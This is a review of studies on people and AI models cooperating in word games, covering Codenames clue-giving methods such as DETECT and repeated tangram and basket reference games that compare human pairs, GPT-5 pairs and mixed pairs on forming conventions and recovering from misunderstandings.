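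Word2vec with GloVe never lost when paired with a copy of itself, but it won only four of ten games when it gave clues to people. It did much better as a guesser. One possible reason is that a human clue giver who sees a wrong guess can try a plainer clue. Jaramillo and colleagues observed that the programs, by contrast, could keep repeating a clue the person had not understood. But GPT-2 did better giving clues than guessing, and ten games per row is too few to support a firm conclusion. Even eight wins against three, the largest gap in the table, would occur about 7 per cent of the time between two equally good guessers.

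Jaramillo and colleagues also noticed that people's clues relied on abstract ideas and subtle relationships that the programs had trouble identifying. The ten people did not play with one another, so it is unclear how many of the 19 losses a human partner would have avoided.

### DETECT and clues that people understand

Testing clues one at a time takes less work than playing whole games. In a single-player online version of Codenames, de Rijk and Mareček had people try clues from three association models, which looked for synonyms, words that often occur together, and words with common properties. Koyyalagunta, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Playing Codenames with Language Graphs and Word Embeddings*, ran a much larger test because they thought that games between programs rewarded the wrong clues. For example, a word2vec clue giver may give the clue "duke" for SLUG. A word2vec guesser will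 pick the right card, but a person probably won't.

They traced the poor clues to three weaknesses. Some clues were obscure, such as "djedkare", an Egyptian king of the 25th century BC, for EGYPT and KING. Others were so general that they fitted many of the words on the board, such as "machine" for KEY and CROWN. Embeddings built from ordinary text also miss some relations that people find obvious, such as a finger being part of a hand, because the two words don't necessarily appear in the same contexts.

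Their remedy, DETECT, is an extra score that the program adds to its usual score for a clue. It combines a measure of how common the clue word is with similarity in the dictionary-based embedding dict2vec:

DETECT(c) = λ₁ · FREQ(c) + λ₂ · [Σ d(c, b) − max d(c, r)]

Here d is similarity in dict2vec. The sum is over the intended words b and the maximum is over the opponent's words r, so the second part favours clues whose dictionary meaning is close to the intended words and far from even the closest of the opponent's words. In most versions, the weights λ₁ and λ₂ were both 2.

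FREQ penalizes a clue word according to n, the number of documents that contain it in a sample of 1,701 from Wikipedia. It equals −1/n for most words, and −1 for any word in more than 1,667 documents. A word found in one document therefore scores −1, a word in ten scores −0.1, and a word in 100 scores −0.01. Since FREQ penalizes common words heavily only when they appear in nearly every document, the dictionary part presumably does more than FREQ to discourage vague clues like "machine".

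Suppose, using invented numbers, that "djedkare" scores 1.2 for EGYPT and KING on the program's usual measure and "pharaoh" scores 1.0. Without DETECT, the program chooses "djedkare". If "djedkare" is in one document and "pharaoh" is in 50, DETECT's frequency part subtracts 2 from the score for "djedkare" and 0.04 from the score for "pharaoh". If the bracketed dictionary term is 0 for "djedkare" and 0.8 for "pharaoh", the dictionary part adds nothing to the first score and 1.6 to the second. The totals are then −0.8 for "djedkare" and 2.56 for "pharaoh", so the program chooses "pharaoh".

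Koyyalagunta and colleagues tested the clues on American workers from Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a board of 20 words and one clue, and ranked the words that fitted it best. Every clue stood for two words, but workers could list up to four. Precision is the share of intended words that appeared in a worker's first two choices, and recall is the share that appeared anywhere in the list. The study used 60 boards and collected 1,440 judgements, 60 for each of the 24 set-ups. The table shows percentages for programs that chose clues by Kim and colleagues' rule that every intended word should be closer to the clue than any wrong word. BabelNet is a large network of words and the relations between them. BERT is a language model whose embeddings the researchers averaged over many contexts.

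| Source of associations | Precision without DETECT | Precision with DETECT | Recall without DETECT | Recall with DETECT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BabelNet | 50.0 | 54.2 | 60.8 | 64.2 |
| BERT | 30.0 | 60.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| fastText | 57.5 | 66.7 | 59.2 | 70.8 |
| GloVe | 50.8 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 72.5 |
| GloVe, 10,000 commonest words | 56.0 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 72.9 |
| word2vec | 46.7 | 65.0 | 55.8 | 67.5 |

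Without DETECT, people's first two choices included only 30 to 57.5 per cent of the intended words. DETECT improved both measures every time. The gains in precision were statistically significant for BERT, GloVe and word2vec, but not for the other three.

Koyyalagunta and colleagues also tried their own softer scoring rule, which adds up a clue's similarity to the targets and subtracts half its similarity to the closest wrong card. Under this rule, a clue with a wide safety margin scores higher than one that barely passes. DETECT helped here too, although it raised fastText's precision by less than two points. Across both rules, the median relative gain in precision was 18 per cent. The study's headline figure of "up to 102.8%" is for BERT, whose clues were by far the worst before DETECT was applied.

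It is harder to say which part of DETECT mattered. Limiting GloVe to the 10,000 most common words should already remove most obscure clues, yet DETECT still raised that version's precision by 6.7 points. This suggests that the dictionary part helped, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. DETECT also didn't always produce a plainer clue. For GERMANY and AFRICA, it changed GloVe's clue from "europe" to "namibia", which works well only if the guesser knows that Namibia was once a German colony.

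Precision is also an imperfect measure of success in a game. On one board, two of the programs gave "salmon" as a clue for FISH and BISON. A person would find FISH and probably miss BISON, but the only other words related to "salmon" were PIRATE and PORT, which belonged to the same team as FISH and BISON. Guessing either one would count as an error in this test but earn a point in Codenames.

The workers saw isolated clues, so neither side could learn about the other. DETECT makes clues easier for people in general and gives everyone the same clue, like "loan", the safe clue for a stranger in the BANK example. Bills and colleagues similarly criticized all the earlier Codenames research for seeking the one model or strategy that would work best with a whole population of partners.

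### A language model beside a human clue giver

Language models removed some of the difficulties that DETECT was meant to fix, because they cover a wide vocabulary and the ordinary relations between words. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Cooperative Games*, Sidji, Smith and Rogerson (2024) studied 54 participants in ten groups. Each group played three rounds of Codenames, with a language model assisting the clue givers. The researchers watched the games and then held focus groups.

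The assistant helped players search for clues, supporting both divergent thinking (coming up with many possibilities) and convergent thinking (narrowing them down to an answer). A clue giver needs both, first to find words that might link several targets and then to choose one that avoids the assassin.

But the assistant interfered with what Sidji and colleagues call team mental models, the players' understanding of how their teammates think. A clue is normally evidence of how the clue giver thinks. If the assistant came up with the clue, her partner learns less about her and may even draw the wrong conclusion. This is only one possible explanation, but if it is right, good clues from an assistant can make teammates slower to learn about each other.

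The AI's presence weakened social connections between teammates but strengthened them across the two teams. It also raised doubts among many players about the "spirit of the game", which is understandable when much of the pleasure comes from a friend working out what you meant.

An AI that suggests clues to a human player faces a different problem from one that plays the game itself. In the BANK example, an assistant could list both "river" and "loan" without knowing who is guessing. A clue giver who knows that her partner is a keen rower would choose "river". She uses her own model of her partner and can reject any suggestion her partner would misread. Good results from such a team therefore don't show that the AI could communicate with the guesser on its own. Poor results could just as easily come from the clue giver's choice among the suggestions.

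### A language model as the clue giver

van Schelven (2026), in *Comparing Trust in Large Language Models using the game Codenames*, notes that some players in Sidji and colleagues' study wanted to try playing one-on-one with the AI as clue giver. This bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, dated July 2026, gave 19 Dutch adults a partner of that kind. The clue giver was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that was already well behind the strongest models. Participants had to find ten targets on a board of 25 words. They began with ten points, and each clue cost one point and each wrong card another.

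Each of the 19 participants played three games, one with a clue giver that made optimistic comments on the play, one with a neutral one and one with a pessimistic one. The program used the same instructions to produce clues each time and wrote the comments in a separate step, so that the personality could not affect the clues. Participants then ranked the three clue givers by usefulness. Fourteen put the neutral one first and 15 put the pessimistic one last. Twelve ranked them in the order neutral, optimistic, pessimistic. Agreement this strong would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

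Most of the clues were plain, such as "school" and "music". A few used popular culture, such as "Cinderella" for SHOE and BALL, or "Kelly" for GRACE and HOLLYWOOD, after the actress Grace Kelly. The model's usual mistake, like that of earlier language models, was not checking the rest of the board. For example, it gave "music: 2" for BEAT and JAM when FLUTE, which was not a target, was also on the board, even though it had been instructed to avoid such clues. Van Schelven reports that these mistakes often frustrated the players, who had picked a word that seemed obvious.

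After the experiment, many participants asked to see the model's reasoning for a clue that had puzzled them, and van Schelven showed them the logs. Several people enjoyed the games and some asked for more rounds. The thesis analyses rankings rather than wins and has no human clue giver for comparison, so it does not establish how well the model communicated.

### Which role suits the AI, and what ratings measure

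The simulations suggested that when only one partner can adapt, it should be the clue giver. The live trials show no clear advantage for either role. In Jaramillo and colleagues' study, pairs won 10 of 20 games with the program giving clues and 11 of 20 with the program guessing. Neither program learned about its partner, so those results don't test the prediction from the simulations. The other Codenames trials all used AI to produce clues, so no study in this set tested a language model guessing live from a person's clues. The nearest evidence is from the replayed Decrypto games.

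In *Effects of Communication Directionality and AI Agent Differences in Human-AI Interaction*, Ashktorab, Dugan and colleagues (2021) studied both roles in a game similar to Taboo, in which one player gives clues until the other guesses a secret word. They recruited 199 people through Mechanical Turk and compared players who believed their partner was human with players who believed it was an AI. According to Koyyalagunta and colleagues, one of the three agents chose words by learning from the words on Taboo cards, one by reinforcement learning, and one by counting answers in the Small World of Words data. Game results and people's ratings of their partner's intelligence, likeability and rapport differed significantly between agents.

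Such ratings are not a substitute for scores. In van Schelven's experiment, comments on the game changed how useful people found a clue giver, even though the instructions for its clues stayed the same. Players in Sidji and colleagues' study got help from their assistant but felt less connected to their teammates. A system could therefore earn better ratings through its manner alone, or give better clues but be less pleasant to play with.

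Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues had people think aloud while playing a cooperative word-guessing game with an AI, then ran a larger study with a survey after play. People who won more often had more accurate estimates of what the AI could do. Knowing the AI's limits may help someone win, for instance by letting them avoid clues that depend on a pun it will miss. But winning could also improve people's estimates, since a game that goes well may reveal more about the AI than one that ends early. Either way, a human–AI pair's score partly reflects how well the person understands the AI.

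### Too short to adapt

Live trials with newer models appear to be rare. In Lupu and colleagues' human games of Decrypto, people played as the AI's opponents rather than its partners. Van Schelven's participants played with an AI partner, but its model was not among the strongest of 2026. A stronger model might check the board more carefully and avoid clues like "music: 2". These trials cannot show whether it would also detect that a particular guesser knows nothing about Grace Kelly and adjust its next clue.

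None of the Codenames trials lasted long enough to find out. In Koyyalagunta and colleagues' trial, workers judged single clues. In Jaramillo and colleagues' trial, participants played one game with each program in each role. Sidji and colleagues kept groups together for three rounds, but humans gave the clues. Van Schelven's participants played three games with what was in effect the same clue giver, but the program received only the board, the targets and the state of the current game, so it couldn't carry anything over between games.

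In the simulations, adaptive clue givers took from a couple of turns to more than ten games to learn about a partner, and a person might change too quickly for them to keep up. These trials have not properly tested Summerville's goal of a program that comes to understand its teammates over several games.

Live word games between people and AI have become easier to run. *A Development and Teaching Framework for Codenames* (Morain, Spendlove and Ventura, 2025) introduced a free web version of the game in which any player can be a person or a program. The researchers tried it with 25 graduate students, who could test their own clue-giving programs by guessing for them. The students were learning to build creative programs, and the researchers surveyed them about that. The same software could pair a person with the same AI for dozens of games. Picture games already allow long sessions. In *LLMs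 and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), participants stayed with one partner for 50 rounds.

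## Repeated reference games between people and models

The live Codenames trials were too short for either partner to adapt much. In repeated reference games, the same partners work with the same pictures for several rounds. Three studies from 2026 used these games to compare people with GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, two OpenAI models from 2025. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores matter less than the differences between human pairs, AI pairs and mixed pairs.

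### How people come to use fewer words

Most of these games follow an experiment by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*. Eight pairs of students played with a screen between partners, who each had cards showing the same 12 tangrams, abstract figures made from seven simple shapes. In each of six rounds, the clue giver had to get the guesser to put the cards in a new order. One clue giver first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended up calling it "the ice skater". On average, clue givers used 41 words per figure in the first round and eight in the sixth. Guessers put only 2 per cent of the figures in the wrong place.

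Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the shortening as a way for partners to save effort together. It is often easier for a clue giver to offer a rough description and let the guesser accept it, question it or suggest something better than to compose a perfect one alone. Once both have accepted a description, they can use it again without discussing it. A simple description followed by an "okay" was enough for 18 per cent of the figures in the first round and 84 per cent in the sixth.

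Part of the reduction in words could have come from elimination, since the last few cards in a round are easy to tell apart. In the first round, clue givers used about 4.6 fewer words with each successive card. By the sixth round, the drop was only 0.4 words per card, even though elimination helped as much as before. By then, the pairs were relying on descriptions they had already agreed on.

Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, found the same pattern in 83 pairs who played by text chat. Clue givers shortened their description of a figure more if the guesser had identified it correctly last time. The effect was limited to that figure, so general confidence or fatigue alone could not explain it. More than half of the words in the final descriptions had appeared in the first ones, and words that the clue giver had used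 for only one figure were the most likely to remain.

The names were also typical of conventions between two partners, in that they differed from pair to pair. For one figure, several pairs chose "ghost", "flying" or "angel", while many others chose something that hardly anyone else used. Each pair's descriptions became more stable and less like those of other pairs. Earlier experiments had shown that such names do not carry over when a new guesser joins.

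### From repeated pictures to new boards

A name for one card is of little use in Codenames, where boards rarely repeat, but a better idea of how the partner sees things could help on the next board. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people gain this from a reference game.

Each member of 151 pairs first described 20 tangrams alone. The pair then played a reference game with ten other tangrams, and afterward described the original 20 for each other, without feedback. Some of the original figures looked like ones from the game. For example, one figure in the game and two outside it might all resemble a person walking. After the game, partners described these undiscussed figures in more similar terms than before. The more an undiscussed figure looked like one from the game, the closer a person's description of it was to what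 they had said about the game figure.

The effect was small, an increase of about 0.03 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. Some of it may have come from writing for a partner rather than alone. Still, it suggests that when a pair agree on a name, their descriptions of related things also become slightly more similar. The same kind of learning would help a Codenames clue giver who has seen a sailor read "bow" as part of a ship predict how the sailor will read "deck" on a later board.

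### Models that followed shorthand but did not use it

Older models could do half of what people do in these games. Hua and Artzi (*Talk Less, Interact Better*, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on sets of four similar photographs that came up six times each. When the models were guessers, they read descriptions from recorded human games. GPT-4 improved over the rounds much as people do, even though the descriptions got shorter.

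None of the five models became more efficient as clue givers without being told to. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini wrote longer messages as the game went on, while two open models mostly repeated themselves. A general instruction to say no more than necessary made GPT-4 and Claude briefer, but they kept changing their wording. The three stronger models behaved like people only when Hua and Artzi told them to shorten every message, reuse words from earlier ones and then keep the shortest version.

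### GPT-5 with people and with itself

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues compared human pairs, pairs of GPT-5 copies and mixed pairs. Each pair played 50 turns in five blocks, and each of ten tangrams came up once per block. The partners alternated roles. The clue giver sent one message, the guesser chose a figure, and both then saw the choice and the right answer. The human players were students, who were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. GPT-5 used its "low" reasoning setting and had the same instructions as the students.

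| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, first block | Words per description, last block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between 20 and 58 | about 30 |

The mixed pairs started level with the AI pairs, but the AI pairs reached 86 per cent by the second block. The AI pairs also reused the most wording from one block to the next, and by the end their overlap was about twice that of the human pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, overlap rose from 0.23 to 0.43 in human pairs but only from 0.23 to 0.30 in mixed pairs.

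In games between people, 68 per cent of descriptions of the figures were analogies, such as "the ice skater", and 12 per cent were geometric, listing shapes and positions. In games between copies of GPT-5, only 5 per cent were pure analogies. Most of the rest combined analogy with geometry or were wholly geometric.

Jones and colleagues also checked whether clue givers stayed closer to an earlier description if that description had worked. People did this with both kinds of partner, and GPT-5 did it with another copy of itself. But when GPT-5 described figures to a person, success made no significant difference to how much of the old wording it kept.

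In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its messages very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Mixed pairs now used about as many words as human pairs. People took the AI for a human 59 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent under the original instructions, and the AI now stayed closer to descriptions that had worked. Accuracy rose slightly, but both accuracy and overlap in wording remained well below the levels of human pairs. Copies of GPT-5 did very well together under the same instructions, so the shorter style had not simply made the model worse at the game.

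### Twelve baskets and free conversation

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, stayed closer to the 1986 design. The clue giver saw 12 pictures of baskets in a set order and had to get the guesser to reproduce it. The guesser also had a few extra baskets that were not in the clue giver's set. Each pair played four rounds, with the same baskets in a new order each time. The partners kept their roles and could exchange as many messages as they liked. The AI was GPT-5.2, with its reasoning set to "none" so that it would reply quickly.

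They tried every combination of person and AI in the two roles. The last column of the table is the average change in accuracy per round, in percentage points.

| Clue giver | Guesser | Pairs | Accuracy, first round | Change per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 |
| Person | AI | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 (not significant) |
| AI | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 |
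| AI | AI | 18 | 92% | −5.3 |

Only the human pairs improved. When the AI described baskets to a person, it began slightly ahead of the human pairs, but if accuracy fell by 15 points a round, it would drop from 85 per cent to about 40 per cent by the fourth round. In later rounds, the AI sometimes went through the baskets in the wrong order or described one it had already covered. It also used more and more new words for baskets the guesser had already found, and guessers who asked for clarification did not always get useful answers.

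When a person gave the clues, the main problem was effort, as these pairs used far more words and turns than any other kind, partly because the AI kept asking for confirmation. One clue giver called a basket "the front facing rabbit with red eyes", and the AI asked whether it was the one with little feet. The person adopted that detail and by the last round was calling the basket "the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2 placed the basket correctly but mentioned the red eyes again in its reply. The person adapted to the AI's wording much more than the AI adapted to the person's.

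Guessers noticed the difference too. They rated how much the collaboration had improved, and the average was 4.9 out of 5 for those with a human clue giver and 2.1 for those with an AI.

### The pseudo-dyad control

Two partners may use the same words because they have agreed on them, or because both would have chosen those words anyway. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these possibilities with a control called a pseudo-dyad, an artificial pair made from the records of two real pairs.

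The method starts with a round in which one pair identified a figure. A program then looks for a round in which a different pair identified the same figure at about the same point in their session. Where possible, the two rounds also have a similar number of turns and the same outcome. The researchers then measure how much wording the two pairs share. All the players have talked about the figure before, but not with anyone from the other pair.

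Suppose that one human pair calls a figure "the batman" and another calls it "the crown". An artificial pair made of one person from each would not share a name for the figure. But if two AI pairs both write "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch", an artificial pair made from them will share as much wording as the real ones. We then cannot tell from the overlap what either pair has learned together.

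Wang and colleagues compared 42 recorded human pairs with 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies, this time using the "high" reasoning setting. The board had 20 coloured tangram pieces, the guesser could ask questions, and the partners swapped roles after each correct guess. Among people, about one turn in five contained wording the partners shared, and the odds of this were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial pairs of people. Among the AI pairs, 97.9 per cent of turns contained shared wording when the partners had a shared history, and 98.2 per cent did when they had none.

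This result undermines any claim that AI pairs have formed conventions just because they use the same words. It is weaker evidence that they had formed none, because the measure could barely detect any further effect of shared history. A turn counted as shared if it contained even one shared expression, and GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words, against seven for people, so nearly every turn counted in both conditions. When Wang and colleagues looked at how much shared wording each round contained, the real AI pairs scored modestly higher than the artificial ones in the middle of the session.

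The length of the descriptions also supports the same conclusion. The second time a figure came up, people cut their descriptions from 29 words to 15 on average, while GPT-5 went from 72 to 69. The AI sessions ended as soon as a player revealed one of the hidden labels that stood in for mouse clicks, so each figure came up only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. Longer sessions might have led to more adaptation, but people had already nearly halved their descriptions by the second mention.

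### Why AI pairs improved in one study and declined in another

Jones and colleagues found that AI pairs became almost perfect, while Zeng and colleagues found that AI pairs got worse. The games differed in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures | 10 tangrams | 12 baskets | 20 coloured tangram pieces |
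| Roles | alternated every turn | fixed | swapped after a correct guess |
| Messages | one per turn | free conversation | questions allowed |
| Feedback | after every choice | after each full round | after every guess |
| Clue giver had to follow an order | no | yes | no |
| Model and reasoning setting | GPT-5, low | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5, high |
| Accuracy of AI pairs | rose from 56% to 99% | fell from 92% to 77% | 95% overall, lower in later rounds |

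Losing track of the order probably explains much of the decline in the basket game. If a clue giver perfectly describes the seventh basket when the guesser needs the sixth, the pair loses accuracy even though the guesser understood every word. This mistake could not happen in Jones and colleagues' game, which highlighted one figure at a time.

Switching on the model's reasoning also seems to have helped. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the AI games with low, medium or high reasoning, accuracy stayed between 83 and 100 per cent and ended at 92 per cent or higher. They conclude that there was still no sign of common ground because accuracy did not rise steadily, but pairs that start at 92 or 100 per cent have little room to improve, and each setting had at most two runs. The original games, where accuracy had dropped to 77 per cent by the fourth round, are a more useful comparison. A simpler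 prompt without extra reasoning did not prevent that decline.

Frequent feedback could explain why Jones and colleagues' AI pairs improved so quickly. After one block, each player had seen a description of every figure and the right answer. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) found that even much smaller models can learn from a record like this. They showed four open models the descriptions from recorded human games and asked which of 12 tangrams the clue giver meant. Without any history, the models did only slightly better than chance (8 per cent). With the earlier descriptions and answers from the same game, their accuracy rose to about 80 per cent.

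How much such a record helps may depend on how clearly it links descriptions to pictures. In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025), seven models followed spontaneous conversations between people matching objects, and none improved consistently from round to round. Free conversation includes false starts, questions and corrections, whereas Tan and colleagues gave their models the correct answer for each earlier trial. The basket game also had free conversation, and its AI guessers lengthened the record by repeating whole descriptions back to the clue giver.

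Alternating roles may also have helped, since each copy of GPT-5 had to both use and understand the descriptions. No study has changed the roles while keeping everything else the same.

Order-tracking cannot fully explain the declines, however. Wang and colleagues' AI pairs also failed more often in later rounds, even with high reasoning, immediate feedback and no order to follow. Their players had to deal with a growing record of messages and boards, on which the pieces gradually moved. Tan and colleagues also saw one of their four models get worse in later rounds, and they suspect it had trouble with long inputs.

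Results also depend on which models play. *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (2025) reports that AI pairs stayed at 10 to 30 per cent accuracy over six rounds, while people rose from 78 to 96 per cent. The five models were given the full conversation and reports of their accuracy, and the clue givers' first descriptions seemed largely accurate. Because the AI pairs struggled with the basic task, their results reveal little about whether a more capable pair would form conventions.

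### Did the AI pairs form conventions?

Jones and colleagues argue that their AI pairs formed genuine conventions. Two copies of GPT-5 got only 56 per cent right in the first block and then improved rapidly. If they had understood each other just because they were alike, they should have done well from the start. They also kept more of a description's wording after it had worked. Both facts suggest that they learned during the game.

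They may still have learned little that was specific to their partner. A guesser with a complete record can find the old description closest to the new one and choose the figure that was correct last time. This only works if the clue giver describes the figure in nearly the same way again, but another copy of GPT-5 that had just played a different game might do that just as well.

The experiment had no control for shared history, but swapping partners between AI pairs after the third block would provide one. If accuracy stayed near 99 per cent, the players would have learned about the figures and relied on a common style. If it fell back towards 56 per cent, each pair must have developed its own conventions. A result in between would show how much each factor contributed.

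The same doubt applies to the AI pairs that used Jones and colleagues' instructions to be brief. Separate copies of a model might all produce a label such as "leaping dancer", even though it looks much more like a human convention than a 56-word description does. In the word-association tests, one model answered "beach" with "sand" all 100 times. A pair of such models could use short, stable names without having to agree on them.

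Pairing different models gives a rough idea of how much depends on a common style. Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro, trying each model in both roles, and accuracy fell from 92 or 83 per cent in the first round to 50 per cent in the last. With Claude Opus 4.5, it began at 25 or 33 per cent, then fell to 8 per cent in one arrangement and rose to 62 in the other. Each pairing was again run only once or twice, without much reasoning, so the results may reflect trouble with the task as much as with the partner. They are still a reason not to assume that all language models are familiar partners for one another, although mixing models made little difference in Codenames.

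### Do models fail because words cost them nothing?

Every word takes people time and effort, and a language model has no comparable reason to be brief, which explains the long descriptions well. None of the three 2026 studies penalised length, and all of them found AI pairs wordy. Zeng and colleagues found this even after asking GPT-5.2 to be concise. AI pairs became brief only when Jones and colleagues specifically told them to keep messages very short and shorten them as the game went on. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) addresses this through training, rewarding a model for being understood and penalising it for longer messages.

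Length could also affect how well the human partner learns. A person who has read ten descriptions of about 50 words each will probably not remember which triangle was on the left of which figure, while GPT-5 can look back at the exact text. Long descriptions that are reused almost unchanged would therefore help an AI guesser much more than a human one, which fits the difference between AI pairs and mixed pairs.

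But the second experiment by Jones and colleagues shows that message length alone does not explain the failure with people. Their instructions shortened the AI's messages to human length, yet the accuracy of mixed pairs barely improved. Hua and Artzi's experiments had already shown that a model can write short messages and still choose different words each time. A penalty on length would not by itself teach a model to choose words that its particular partner understands.

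### Do people and models see the figures differently?

Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need compatible ways of interpreting the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. A person may see a dancer's raised arm in a shape that the model interprets as a bird's wing. Telling the model to use analogies would not fix this, because it could still choose the wrong analogy.

In Tan and colleagues' tests, people who had not played the original games understood the descriptions fairly well from the start, while the models needed the game history to do so. People and models also had difficulty with different descriptions. In games presented in their original order, the correlation between a model's accuracy and people's accuracy on each trial ranged from 0.10 to 0.27, compared with 0.42 between two halves of the human group.

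The recorded games had two to six players. With history from the same group, the models reached about 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 30 to 50 per cent with history from other groups. Removing just the earlier descriptions of the figure in question also kept accuracy low. The models had learned what a group called a particular figure, but they could not work out from the group's other names how its members would see a new one, the kind of learning that would carry over to a new Codenames board. However, the models were small and open, and they read the games without taking part in them.

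Simpler vision models do poorly with human descriptions too. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, tested six models that place pictures and text in a common embedding, using the first descriptions from the games that Hawkins, Frank and Goodman recorded. The models picked the right tangram 15 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with 77 to 80 per cent for people. On a larger set of 1,013 tangrams, two of these models tended to do worse on the figures that people also find hard to name, though the relationship was weak.

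Differences in how people and GPT-5 interpret the figures do not fully explain the results, either. Two copies of GPT-5 presumably interpret a figure in much the same way, yet they started at 56 per cent, almost the same as the mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5. The gap opened later, as the AI pairs learned from feedback and the mixed pairs learned much less.

The type of picture also matters. In the basket game, people understood GPT-5.2's first descriptions slightly better than they understood each other's. Clue givers can describe a basket literally, by its handle, lid and colour. But they can often describe a tangram only by its arrangement of shapes or by what it resembles, so differences in interpretation cause more misunderstanding. Codenames is closer to the tangrams, because a clue works only if the guesser sees the same connection as the clue giver.

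Jones and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for each role in the mixed pairs, so we cannot tell from the combined score of 70 per cent whether most errors occurred when GPT-5 was guessing or when it was giving clues. As guesser, the model may have failed to recognise what the person saw in the figure, and as clue-giver, it may have used analogies that meant little to the person. These problems call for different remedies.

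## What happens after a misunderstanding

How partners can recover from a misunderstanding depends on the game. When a guesser picks a wrong card in Codenames, both players learn that something went wrong, but the clue giver can respond only with another clue. In the basket game, partners could ask each other questions. A clue giver can also check a clue before sending it and, without the partner's help, replace it if it looks risky.

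### When a wrong guess is revealed

A clue giver recovers well by working out what the guesser was thinking and choosing a next clue that avoids the failed link. The guesser has to rule out the wrong card and reconsider the interpretation that led to it.

The clue giver's task is harder than it looks, because the guesser may be using the extra pick to return to an earlier clue. In the Duet games that Shaikh and colleagues recorded, the guesser could keep guessing until they got one wrong.

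In an invented game, the clue giver says "ocean: 2" for WHALE and SHELL, and the guesser picks WHALE and stops. The next clue is "pilot: 1" for EPISODE, meaning the first episode of a television series. The guesser picks SHIP, a bystander, which ends the turn. She may have thought of the pilots who guide ships into harbour, or she may have been looking for the second "ocean" word first, planning to use her second guess on "pilot".

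| Why the guesser picked SHIP | Card that needs a new clue | Next clue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A different association: she thought of a harbour pilot | EPISODE | "television: 1" |
| A leftover guess: she took SHIP for the missing "ocean" card | SHELL | "beach: 1", leaving the extra guess for EPISODE |

If the clue giver says "beach" to a guesser who had been thinking of harbour pilots, the guesser will find SHELL but may then waste her extra guess on another card she connects with pilots.

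Bayes' rule can weigh the two explanations. Suppose this guesser returns to an old clue first one time in five, and then picks SHIP for "ocean" with probability 0.6. Otherwise she responds to "pilot" and picks SHIP with probability 0.3. The leftover explanation has a weight of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and the different association has a weight of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so the different association is twice as likely and "television" is the better choice. If she had already read "deck" as part of a ship, the clue giver might raise the 0.3 to 0.6, which would make a different association four times as likely. A program that compares each guess only with the latest clue, as White and colleagues' clue giver does, would always treat SHIP as a response to "pilot".

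When several cards are left over, the clue giver can also give an "infinity" clue. This removes the limit on guesses, but the guesser then doesn't know how many cards the new clue covers, according to the Codenames app's *Rules and clues*.

All of this reasoning requires a record of earlier turns. In the *MINDGAMES* contest, players had a log of earlier clues and guesses. One log shows the clue "metal: 3", correct guesses of BRASS and PLANT, and then an invalid guess, so the guesser's partner could see that one "metal" card had not been guessed. The prompts described in *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* list the remaining words and, for the guesser, the current clue, but include no earlier clues or wrong guesses. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), a study that trains models on Codenames, treats every clue and guess as a separate task, so models can learn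 to make good associations but get no practice at recovering from a mistake.

### Learning from wrong guesses in Concept

The board game Concept tests how well a guesser recovers from a misunderstanding. The clue giver marks icons from a fixed set of 118. For the Eiffel Tower, the marked icons might be "building" and "metal", plus a flag in blue, white and red. The guesser learns only whether each guess is right, and the clue giver can add or remove icons after a wrong one.

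For *Do You Get the Hint?*, Gevers and Daelemans (2025) collected records of 100 online games in each of four languages, with about 1,000 rounds per language. They gave the human clues to seven language models, including Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini. In a static version, the model received the final set of clues and had ten guesses, and its wrong guesses went into the next prompt. In a dynamic version, the clues changed step by step as they had in the original game. The model also received the human players' wrong guesses, and at each step it could guess as many times as they had.

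People found the answer in 92 per cent of the English rounds. The models found it in 27 to 35 per cent in the static version and only 21 to 31 per cent in the dynamic one. The gap was wider in French, Dutch and Spanish.

The headline comparison, 92 per cent for people against 35 per cent for the best model, is unfair to the models because people could keep guessing after ten attempts and a game could have several guessers. Only 63 per cent of rounds ended in success within ten human guesses, which narrows the gap but is still nearly twice the best model's rate. The lower scores in the dynamic version are also hard to interpret. If people solved a round quickly, the model got only a few guesses instead of ten, so it may have done worse because it had fewer guesses, not because it failed to use the changing clues.

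The models' mistakes are better evidence of poor recovery. Models often repeated a wrong answer even though the prompt listed it as wrong. They also sometimes ignored the main category, for example by guessing something other than a building when the first clue was "building". When both people and a model found the answer, the model generally needed fewer guesses. The models therefore did well when their first idea was roughly right but struggled to abandon a wrong one.

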